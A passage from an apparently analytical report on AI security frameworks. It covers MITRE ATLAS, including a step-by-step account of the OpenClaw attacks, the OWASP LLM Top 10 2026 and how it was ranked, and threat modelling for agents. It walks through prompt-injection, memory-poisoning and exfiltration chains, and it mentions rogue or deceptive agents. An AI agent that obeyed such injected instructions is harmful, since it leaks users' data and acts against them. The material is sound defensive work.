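ATLAS also does not rate severity. It would help the shop think of the refund fraud, but the shop would have to find the figures it needs to calculate its expected loss elsewhere. The damage from one technique also varies greatly between companies. "AI Agent Tool Invocation" might cause a wrong calendar entry at one company and an emptied bank account at another.

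### Agent techniques and Zenity

Most of the agent techniques in version 5.0.0 came from MITRE's work with Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. The release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, and Zenity lists all of them except triggered prompt injection as products of the collaboration. The two organisations adapted those 14 from Zenity's open-source list, the AI Agents Attack Matrix.

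Several of the techniques reveal what an agent can do. An attacker who learns which tools the shop's assistant has, which data it can read and what triggers it, such as an incoming email, can judge whether it is worth attacking. With other techniques, the attacker steals passwords from the agent's configuration or from internal documents that the agent can search.

Attackers can also make their changes last. Poisoning a chat thread affects the rest of that conversation, while poisoning memory affects future ones. Changing a configuration file affects every agent that shares it. Attackers can also steal data through the agent's own tools, for example by having it put a customer list into an email or document that looks like normal work.

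In the same release, MITRE renamed an older technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name fits the threat better because the attacker often only has to get the agent to use the tool, without compromising the tool itself.

Zenity describes five more techniques that it helped shape in the first update of 2026. In three of them, an attacker uses an agent's tools to collect credentials, uses them to destroy data, or plants false content where the tools will find it. In the fourth, "AI Agent Clickbait", the attacker designs a web page so that an agent browsing it clicks, copies or downloads something harmful. In the fifth, "AI Service API", the attacker uses an AI provider's interface as part of the attack infrastructure.

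SesameOp, a backdoor found in 2025, inspired the technique "AI Service API". The backdoor received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, so its traffic could look like normal use of an AI product on a network monitor. The attacker used OpenAI's service as a hidden channel and did not need to deceive or damage a model. SesameOp is therefore at the edge of ATLAS's subject, which MITRE's fact sheet describes as threats to AI-enabled systems.

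### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, formerly ClawdBot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can carry out tasks without continuous supervision, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. On 9 February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw dated between 25 January and 3 February. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new "Rapid Response Report" format for such investigations.

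The attack of 25 January is a good example of how a case study works. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record, names the researcher as Jamieson O'Reilly and lists ten steps. The main ones, with details from MITRE's summary, are these:

| Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages. |
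| Initial access | The control pages were exposed to the public internet. |
| Credential access | A configuration file visible in the control page held keys and tokens for services such as Telegram and Slack, in plain text. |
| Execution | O'Reilly gave the agent prompts through the control page. |
| Discovery | He asked for the file containing the agent's system prompt, and the agent replied with its contents. |
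| Privilege escalation | By prompting the agent to use its skills, he gained root access, or full control, inside the container where it ran. |
| Exfiltration | He could have used the tokens to copy private conversations. |
| Impact | He could have sent messages in the user's name. |

The last two steps did not happen, so a reader who counted tactics across case studies without reading the text would wrongly record a data theft and harm to a user. A smaller problem is that PromptRiskDB labels the technique in the execution step "Indirect", although O'Reilly prompted the agent directly. Whether the error is in MITRE's original or PromptRiskDB's copy, it would change any count of direct and indirect injections.

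Much of the attack also relied on ordinary security flaws. A control page open to the internet and passwords in plain text would be serious problems in any software. The agent made them worse because the exposed page gave access to every service the agent was connected to, and to the agent itself, which would carry out instructions in plain English.

The other three attacks relied more on OpenClaw's design. On 26 January researchers demonstrated a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt that could lead to code running on the user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the skill registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The 1 February attack exploited a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, and needed only one click on a link. It let an attacker change the agent's settings, turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host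 computer.

On 3 February researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, published an attack on the OpenClaw agent that began with instructions hidden in a web page. The instructions imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, and the agent ran a script that added instructions to its future system prompts. According to PromptRiskDB, when the victim later greeted the agent, it fetched a list of commands from the researchers' server and carried them out. ATLAS can represent the whole sequence, including the instructions that persisted into later conversations.

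MITRE then matched the techniques to mitigations. Its suggestions for poisoned memory include logging, separating the agent's components and restricting its permissions. For data theft and destruction through tools, it recommends human approval and limits on tool use when the agent is handling untrusted data. Three techniques, all used in the one-click attack, had no mitigation yet and were "still under investigation": malicious links, escape from the container to the host computer, and changes to the agent's configuration.

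The four cases can't show which techniques criminals are most likely to use, because they are attacks that researchers chose to develop and publish. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, nevertheless writes that the team identified "chokepoint techniques" on which adversaries rely. MITRE names prompt injection, tool invocation and configuration changes as the most common. These are still sensible places to put defences, since blocking a step that many attacks share stops all of them.

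The report also claims seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but states that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realised elsewhere. At least five techniques in its table, including context poisoning and changes to agent configuration, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. It would be more accurate to call them general techniques for attacking agents, which researchers had now tried on OpenClaw. The OpenClaw community organised its own draft, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, around the framework.

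### Incidents, exercises and vendors

ATLAS labels each case study as either an incident or an exercise. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* lists SesameOp and a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, as incidents. The exercises it lists include a 2019 project in which Brown University researchers targeted OpenAI's GPT-2. MITRE's release notes for 2021 and September 2025 give only the total number of case studies, so readers have to count the labels in the data to find what share are real incidents.

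All four OpenClaw cases came from researchers, although MITRE's report introduces them as "critical incidents". CyberDefenders is wrong to call the ATLAS case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". The report's table of techniques marks only supply-chain compromise and data theft through an agent's tools as realised, and the other rated techniques as demonstrated.

ATLAS does include real incidents, some of them expensive. MITRE's fact sheet lists losses of over $77 million from an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. Exercises are also worth recording, because they let defenders learn of an attack from a researcher instead of a criminal. O'Reilly's work was an exercise, but the exposed control pages he found were on the public internet, where anyone could have found them. An exercise shows that an attack is possible, and sometimes that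 many systems are vulnerable to it, but not how often attackers try it.

Vendors supply a good part of the content, including Zenity's techniques and the case studies from Trend Micro and HiddenLayer. Much of the recent growth came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE began in 2024 with members of its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. That is over a quarter of the techniques and sub-techniques in the May 2026 release and about a third of the case studies. These figures don't measure vendors' share, because the 16 contributors they thank include five banks and a hospital company as well as security companies such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet.

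Security vendors are well placed to contribute because they study attacks for a living and see many customers' systems. They also have a commercial interest in what the catalogue includes. Zenity tells prospective customers that alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS is becoming a "procurement signal", and its own research supplied the techniques for agents. That interest doesn't invalidate the techniques, and HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, for example, worked regardless of its commercial purpose. But the number of entries on a subject partly reflects who had the time and motive to write them, so it is a poor guide for setting a company's security budget.

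### Where ATLAS meets ATT&CK

ATLAS and ATT&CK are designed to complement each other. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends that testers use both in one exercise. For example, a red team might draw on ATLAS for poisoned documents, a jailbreak and tool misuse, and on ATT&CK for the surrounding steps of using stolen passwords and exfiltrating data.

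Keeping ATLAS consistent with ATT&CK takes work. In its plan for Secure AI, MITRE Engenuity (2024) promised to align ATLAS with the current version of ATT&CK. On 28 April 2026, ATT&CK version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, in which the attacker hides, and Defense Impairment, in which the attacker damages the defences (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). The ATLAS release a month later still had Defense Evasion. A team that combines both catalogues therefore has to decide where to put an attacker who turns off an agent's confirmation prompts. ATLAS files this under Defense Evasion, but it looks more like impairment than stealth.

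ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI. Hermes Codex, an unofficial blog, reports that version 19 already included techniques and campaigns in which attackers used AI. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" (MITRE's October *Updates*, 2026) to the part of ATT&CK on company networks. It also added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure.

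Using AI to break into an ordinary server belongs in ATT&CK, because the target and most of the steps are conventional, while poisoning a model's training data belongs in ATLAS. Cases like SesameOp, where the attacker controls ordinary malware through an AI service, are harder to place, as are attacks on agents that have the same access to a company's network as an employee. ATT&CK's section on company networks now has 227 techniques and tracks 178 groups of attackers, so a security team that already uses it may prefer to record such cases there. Another team may record them in ATLAS, so anyone who combines the two sets of records will need to check for the same attack under two identifiers.

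## The OWASP Top 10 for large language model applications

ATLAS describes the techniques attackers use but doesn't rank them by importance. The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications ranks ten risks from most to least serious.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for a similar list for web applications. Neither list has legal force. But auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, which sells security testing for AI agents.

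### The 2023 and 2025 editions

OWASP published the first list in 2023. Steve Wilson, who founded and co-chairs the project behind it, told the security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time. Prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care.

The 2023 list put prompt injection first and insecure output handling second. The 2025 edition, dated 18 November 2024, added two entries, one for leakage of system prompts and one for weaknesses in embeddings. System prompts are the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, and embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Many applications use embeddings to find documents related to a user's question and pass them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

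To make room, OWASP merged two entries into others. Model theft became part of "unbounded consumption", the new name for denial of service, because model extraction can require a huge number of queries. OWASP split insecure plugin design between excessive agency, which covers what a tool may do, and supply chain, which covers where the tool came from. It also renamed "overreliance" to "misinformation", shifting the focus from the user who trusts a wrong answer to the answer itself.

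### The 2026 edition

The current edition is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), dated 3 August. It has 122 pages, up from 46, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the penetration-testing company Citadelo.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. It can come from a user, a document, a tool or stored memory, or hide in an image or audio file. |
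| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaches someone who should not have it. It can leak through logs, tool calls and even response times as well as through answers. |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The system has more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs, so a bad output can become a harmful action. |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or software package from outside contains something harmful, or is not what its supplier claims. |
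| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the model or its data, during training or later, for example in the documents that the system retrieves. |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use of the model interrupts the service, runs up a large bill or lets an attacker copy the model. |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong or misleading output looks credible enough that a person or another program acts on it. |
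| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | An outsider extracts or reconstructs material that the application gives the model but not the user, such as instructions and descriptions of tools. |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Searches by similarity go wrong. For example, one customer's question retrieves another customer's documents. |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The application passes the model's output to a browser, database or other software without checking it, and the output may run as code. |

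Eight of the ten entries changed position. Unbounded consumption rose the most, and improper output handling fell the most, even though that entry now covers more. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post from a company that sells application security tools, explains that the entry now includes programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer, which an attacker can use to send data out. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because everything above it had become more urgent.

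OWASP added no new categories and put new attacks under existing headings. Instructions hidden in images went into prompt injection, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safety behaviour went into poisoning. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list for no benefit. The drawback is that an entry's contents can change while its name stays the same, so comparing its rank across editions is less informative than it looks.

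Because the identifiers follow the ranks, the same identifier can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, so a test report that cites LLM06 without the year is ambiguous. The current edition was also hard to find at first. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading by a Taiwanese blogger, found that on 12 August the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

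### How OWASP made the ranking

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' votes. For 2026 OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that read and sort the records, which found enough detail in 6,639 of them and left out the other 1,075, or about 14 per cent. If some kinds of failure usually get short descriptions, leaving out these records made those failures look rarer than they are.

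OWASP then combined the two sources, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads wanted the list to remain a consensus product and did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. They considered a one-quarter weight enough to move an entry by a "tier" where the votes and incident data diverged sharply.

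Patel points out that the vote reflects what practitioners are worried about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Practitioners' worries are still useful evidence, because they see attacks that never become public and can anticipate a risk before incidents accumulate. But they may worry most about the problems they work on, and, as with ATLAS, some of them sell products for those problems. The incident data provides a check on such interests. Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a Swiss summary in French, names F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo among the project's corporate backers.

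### Whether the weights explain the order

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP found that votes and incidents agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, and reported much the same for excessive agency. The gap between votes and incidents was widest for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents.

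The order depends on both the weights and the scores OWASP applied them to. Help Net Security, ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti all report the weights, but none explains whether those scores were ranks, shares of the vote or something else.

Suppose it averaged ranks. The ranks in this table are invented to fit OWASP's descriptions and do not come from its data.

| Entry | Vote rank | Incident rank | 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents |
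|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 3.75 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 1 | 7.75 |

On these figures, prompt injection comes third. To beat an entry ranked second on both measures, it would have to rank fourth or better on incidents, and OWASP says it was outside the top ten. Ranking it eleventh instead of twelfth would give a score of 3.50 and the same order. Other hypothetical ranks could keep prompt injection first, but only if the entry that came second in the vote came ninth or lower on incidents. That is hard to reconcile with OWASP's account of how well the two measures agreed near the top. So a plain average of ranks probably did not produce the published list.

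An average of scores, weighted 75% for votes and 25% for incidents, could have put prompt injection first. For example, if each were scored out of 100, prompt injection might get 100 for votes and 5 for incidents, for a total of 76.25. Sensitive information disclosure, with 65 and 80, would total 68.75. Prompt injection stays ahead of a rival as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. A lopsided vote would therefore explain the result without further judgement by the editors.

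The statements about the method leave it unclear whether a formula or human judgment set the rankings. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders said that the balance between vote and data determines every final ranking, which suggests a formula. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, which suggests that someone weighed the explanation and made a decision. The vote totals and incident counts for each entry would settle the question.

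It is also hard to tell how much the incident data changed the ranking. Misinformation rose two places from the 2025 edition, but that change reflects both the new method and a new vote. The effect of the data alone is the difference between its final rank and the rank the 2026 vote would have given it. If the vote put it tenth, the data moved it up three places. Unbounded consumption and excessive agency would have risen without the data, the first mainly because practitioners now worry more about costs, and the second because the vote also supported a higher rank. The new method may have visibly changed the position of only one or two entries.

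### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injections to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This effect is real in other fields. For example, few people die of a disease that most people have been vaccinated against, but it would be a mistake to stop vaccinating.

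But a low count could also have other explanations. Attackers may not have tried very often. Victims may not have noticed, especially if the injection was indirect, or they may have noticed and kept quiet.

The classifiers may also have put prompt injections under other headings. When a stranger's email gets the shop's assistant to send out a customer's address, the event fits three categories. It is a prompt injection because of its cause, excessive agency because of the permission that made it possible, and sensitive information disclosure because of its result. If each record received only one label and the descriptions focused on the leaked data, such injections would be missing from the count, and the low figure would be weak evidence of how well defences work.

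OWASP's explanation that defences have kept successful attacks rare is also hard to reconcile with its own view that the model will eventually be fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The two claims could both be true if the defences that work are the ones around the model, because a fooled assistant with no access to anything valuable rarely causes an incident worth recording. In that case, the low count would be evidence for limiting permissions rather than filtering prompts.

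The explanation also applies to risks other than prompt injection. Companies have spent decades trying to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high on incidents. OWASP would need to show why defence keeps one kind of attack out of the incident data so much better than another.

The most useful data for testing this explanation would be the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed. If attackers made 10,000 serious attempts on well-defended systems and 20 succeeded, the defense effect would look convincing. If they made 50 attempts and 20 succeeded, the low count would mostly reflect a lack of interest from attackers. Researchers could also compare companies with strong and weak defenses, adjusting for how much each uses AI. If the explanation is right, the weakly defended companies should have many more successful injections. Few injections in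 both groups would be evidence against it. Finally, someone could reread a sample of the 6,639 records and allow several labels for each. Finding many injections recorded under other headings would also be evidence against the explanation.

Until someone does this, Invicti's statement that the low count measures "defensive spend, not … a shrinking risk" is a hypothesis. Keeping prompt injection near the top is still reasonable because it takes little effort to attempt and nobody has a complete fix, although the incident data doesn't support ranking it there.

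### What the databases count

"Incidents" is a loose term for all 7,714 records. A vulnerability database records flaws in products, and a researcher may have reported a flaw before any criminal used it. A harm database records events, often with no attacker involved. A typical example is a lawyer filing a document full of invented court cases, where there may be no software flaw to report.

The share of records from each kind of database therefore affects the result. Suppose misinformation makes up 5 per cent of the records in the vulnerability databases and 50 per cent of those in the harm database. It would then make up 9.5 per cent of the corpus if nine-tenths of the records came from the vulnerability databases, and 27.5 per cent if half did. The higher figure would not mean that misinformation had become more common.

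Prompt injection fits neither source well because the general weakness is not specific to one product, and a successful attack on a company's private assistant may never become public. By contrast, a flaw in how ordinary software handles a model's output is the kind of flaw vulnerability databases were designed to record. The incident-based ranking therefore partly reflects how easily each type of failure gets into a database.

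*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a commentary by the security company Mend.io, concludes from the data that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker. The reported method doesn't support this, since it sorts and counts records, and the published accounts don't mention losses. The data does suggest that practitioners underrate ordinary errors, especially now that a model's wrong answer can set off an action by another program. Whether such errors are a security matter at all is a separate dispute.

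### From preventing deception to limiting the damage

The project leads open the 2026 edition by advising readers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. OWASP's position has changed considerably since its 2023 comparison with SQL injection, and the list now agrees with David C's essay and NIST's report.

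Citadelo illustrates the advice with a tool that summarises email. The tool only needs to read messages, but many such tools can also send them, so an attacker who gets an instruction into the inbox can send mail in the user's name. This design has three mistakes: the tool has a function it doesn't need, it may be able to act for users other than the one who asked, and it sends mail without anyone confirming. Correcting any one of them limits the harm, even if the model follows the attacker's instruction every time.

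The same reasoning applies to a subtler attack that OWASP added to the prompt injection entry. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes the description. The attacker plants text in a place that employees trust but anyone can write to, such as a feedback form or a bug tracker. An employee's AI assistant reads the text and acts on it with the employee's access, and might copy private code that the attacker couldn't reach directly.

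According to Constantin's summary, Wilson recommends giving the model read-only tools where possible, making its requests under the user's own limited identity, putting a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems, and requiring human approval for anything hard to reverse. For unbounded consumption, OWASP recommends limiting spending as well as the number of requests, because a single request to an agent can set off hundreds of operations. Developers should assume that outsiders will discover hidden context and should put no passwords in it.

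This approach is newer for some entries than for others. Citadelo says the measures against excessive agency changed little from 2025, and NTTデータ先端技術 says the entry's text also changed little, although the entry rose three places. Some mitigations on the list prevent attacks, such as checking a downloaded model's signature, and OWASP still recommends filtering inputs, though with lower priority. Pete Pickerill of Liquibase, a database software company, therefore exaggerated when he told ReversingLabs that every mitigation on the list is about limiting damage after an attack succeeds.

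Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the shift toward containing damage. He expects security teams to respond by adding even more approval steps. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is different on every run, and that an agent with too little freedom cannot find and repair its own faults. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt.

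Maccherone is right that approvals can become a formality. A clerk who has to confirm 300 refunds a day will soon confirm them all without reading. But many limits don't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. The shop's 50-euro cap on automatic refunds applies to the payment, so it works regardless of the model's reasoning. Fast detection also helps less when the harm is irreversible, as when a customer list has already left the company. Maccherone's approach may well be better for small, reversible mistakes, and a company can combine it with limits.

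### Overlapping entries, severity and testing

The 2026 edition includes a diagram, described by both DCOD and Eric, that arranges the entries in three rings and shows why they overlap. The outer ring contains ways into the system: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains conditions that make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, embedding weaknesses and improper output handling. The centre contains the results: disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation. Dashed outlines mark entries that belong to more than one ring. For instance, a compromised tool can both let an attacker in and amplify the damage.

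The diagram is arguably more useful than the ranking, which lists prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure separately even though the first often causes the second. Eric concludes that a company should start at the centre of the diagram, decide which result it could least tolerate, and work outwards. The shop would start with fraudulent payments and arrive at excessive agency. A law firm whose assistant only drafts documents would start with misinformation, which is seventh on the list.

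OWASP distinguishes between some neighbouring entries, such as improper output handling, which covers unsafe use of output, and misinformation, which covers output that is wrong. The scope of the list as a whole is less clear. OWASP says the list covers a model that is one component of an application, and that its separate Top 10 for agentic applications applies once the model can call tools, keep memory and set off consequences. Yet excessive agency, now third, is mainly about a model with tools. Respan acknowledges that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP advises reading both.

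Like ATLAS, the list has no general severity rating for findings, but two entries have their own guides. Invicti reports that the entry on hidden context exposure has a range from informational to critical, and Citadelo reports that the entry on sensitive information judges severity by what a recipient could learn. These guides give no way to compare different kinds of findings, such as a leaked prompt and a fraudulent refund. OWASP has a separate scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

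A company also can't "pass" the Top 10. OWASP puts its testing methods in other documents, the AI Testing Guide and the GenAI Red Teaming Guide, and according to Respan neither specifies which of the ten entries can be tested for in a given application. Someone who can only chat with the shop's assistant can try prompt injection and look for hidden instructions, but can't find out whether the underlying model came from a trustworthy source or whether anyone tampered with its training data. Respan, which sells such tests, recommends reporting those entries as untested, because a clean result on the others gives no information about them.

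## Threat modelling methods and threat lists for AI agents

Threat modelling works out what could go wrong with one particular system, whereas OWASP's Top 10 lists the same ten risks in the same order for every company. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a paper on threats to AI agents, uses four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by practitioners: what the system is, how it could fail, how its makers will respond, and whether their work was good enough.

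Analysts usually answer the first question by drawing a diagram of how data flows through the system. They then mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that different people control or that have different permissions. At each boundary, they ask what an attacker could do.

### STRIDE and an email assistant

Suppose the shop gives its manager an assistant that reads her email, searches company documents and can send messages in her name. Anyone can email her, and the documents include price lists that outsiders are not allowed to see. The assistant passes the emails and the documents it finds to a language model that another company runs, and can message staff, customers or strangers.

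STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat to look for in such a diagram. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article by the security firm Bishop Fox.

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the manager's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be someone else. | A fraudster's email appears to come from a supplier. |
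| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without permission. | An intruder edits a document that the assistant will later find. |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise. | A message goes out in the manager's name, and no record shows whether she or the assistant wrote it. |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not have it. | The assistant quotes a confidential price list to a customer. |
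| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system. | One email sets off thousands of document searches. |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone does what their permissions forbid. | A stranger gets the assistant to search documents that the stranger cannot open. |

STRIDE covers the worst attack on this assistant, which is elevation of privilege (the last row) followed by information disclosure. But the checklist doesn't explain how a stranger could carry it out. An analyst who had never heard of prompt injection would check that the sender was genuine and the attachment was free of malware, then move on to the next arrow. They would miss that an email from a genuine supplier can still contain an attacker's instructions, for instance in an older message quoted at the bottom.

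Bishop Fox also points out that STRIDE diagrams separate processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors, while an agent can be all of these at once. The manager's assistant processes email, may remember what it read, carries text from documents into messages, and acts in her name. Bishop Fox suggests treating agents as potential insider threats, much as a company might plan for a dishonest employee.

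Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, makes the broader criticism that STRIDE is too narrow to cover data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning. This is partly unfair, because analysts who add the training data and the model to the diagram can classify poisoning as tampering and model extraction as information disclosure. Evasion fits less well, since the attacker changes only an input they were already allowed to write. STRIDE also has no natural category for an agent that pursues the wrong goal without being attacked. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point and suggests adapting its categories or adding new ones.

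### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang's own method is MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published it in February 2025. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers and lists threats for each, about fifty in all.

| Layer | What it contains | A threat to the manager's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | The model has a backdoor. |
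| 2. Data operations | Databases, document search and other data handling | An attacker plants a false document in the search index. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkit used to build the agent | A library in the toolkit contains malicious code. |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An intruder on the server takes over the running assistant. |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | The logs contain whole emails, and too many people can read them. |
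| 6. Security and compliance | Safeguards across all the layers, including AI security tools | An AI mail filter misses a hostile email. |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications, users and other agents that the agent deals with | An attacker gets the assistant to misuse its sending tool. |

After examining each layer, the analyst looks for attacks that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker enters through a container in layer 4 and puts malicious data into the agent's data store in layer 2, which poisons the next update of the model in layer 1. The analyst then estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, plans safeguards, and keeps monitoring the system as it changes.

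MAESTRO reveals threats to the manager's assistant that the STRIDE analysis missed because the affected parts weren't in the drawing. Few people sketching an email assistant would include its log files or the toolkit its developers used, but MAESTRO requires them to consider both.

However, none of the seven lists includes prompt injection by name. Huang discusses it only later, as a threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of input. An analyst could still find the attack through "Agent Goal Manipulation" or "Agent Tool Misuse" in layer 7, but would have to know how it works. The layers also group things by technology, not by who controls them, so they don't separate a stranger's email from the manager's own notes. The data-flow diagram does, and an analyst can also use it to find a remedy. To leak the price list by email, an attacker needs the assistant to read outside text,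 open confidential documents and send messages out. If the assistant can draft but not send messages to outside addresses after reading a stranger's email, the price list can't leak this way unless the manager sends the draft.

Bishop Fox expects practitioners to use both methods, and the example supports this, although one invented system can't show which method finds more threats. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors computer networks. This is evidence that people other than its inventor can apply the method, but the paper doesn't compare MAESTRO with another method. A fair comparison would give the same real systems to separate teams, each using one method, and check the threats they found against later attacks and tests.

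For many companies, which method they choose may matter less than whether they do any threat modelling at all. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) write that security teams keep telling them about agents that are already in use without a threat model. This is an impression from conversations, and Huang has an interest in promoting MAESTRO, his own method, but it is plausible because developers can quickly connect a model to a mailbox.

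The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the framework to ten layers in three domains. It adds cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. The extra layers will probably help analysts catch more omissions, but they also make the analysis longer, which is a burden for a small company like the shop.

### What changes when a model acts

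OWASP's paper on agents follows neither STRIDE nor MAESTRO. Its authors thought that a formal method could put off newcomers, and that MAESTRO covers many threats that aren't specific to agents. They list threats directly. The first edition, from February 2025, had 15, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape*, a consultancy's overview. The December 2025 edition has 17, which fall roughly into these groups:

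| Subject | Threats |
|---|---|
| Goals and reasoning | goal manipulation (T6), misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) |
| Memory and false information | memory poisoning (T1), cascading hallucinations (T5) |
| Tools, code and capacity | tool misuse (T2), resource overload (T4), unexpected code execution (T11) |
| Identity, permissions and records | privilege compromise (T3), untraceable actions (T8), identity spoofing (T9) |
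| People | overwhelming human reviewers (T10), manipulating users (T15) |
| Several agents | communication poisoning (T12), rogue agents (T13), human attacks on multi-agent systems (T14), protocol abuse (T16) |
| Outside components | supply chain compromise (T17) |

The revised text still states that OWASP has not introduced a separate supply chain threat, because its list for language models already covers the subject, although there is now such a threat, T17.

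Persistent memory is one of the main differences between an agent and a simple chatbot. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until an AI travel agent's memory records chartered flights as free, and then books them. In another, someone puts a false refund policy into memory shared by several customer-service agents, so even agents the attacker never contacted issue improper refunds. Deleting the original message doesn't help once the agent has stored its contents. OWASP therefore recommends keeping snapshots of memory, which let investigators see what changed and restore an earlier version.

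Agents also act with delegated authority, so the confused deputy that David C described becomes a practical problem of permissions. *OWASP ASI03*, a guide from the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes several ways this goes wrong. A manager agent with wide access may hand all of it to a worker agent that needs only a little. An agent may keep one session's credentials in memory, where a later session can misuse them. An agent with few permissions may pass a valid-looking instruction to one with many. OWASP recommends checking that the user behind a request is entitled to what the agent is about to do. This works well when there is a clear user, but less well when an agent starts a task because an email arrived.

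Tool choice is difficult to secure because actions that are each permitted can be harmful in combination. In an OWASP example, an attacker's email takes over an office assistant. The assistant searches the user's files for sensitive information, as it is allowed to do, and puts what it finds in a calendar invitation to the attacker. Blocking outgoing email would not have stopped this, and few people think of a calendar as a way to send documents. Checking each tool separately would allow both steps. An effective safeguard must track where the data came from and where it is going.

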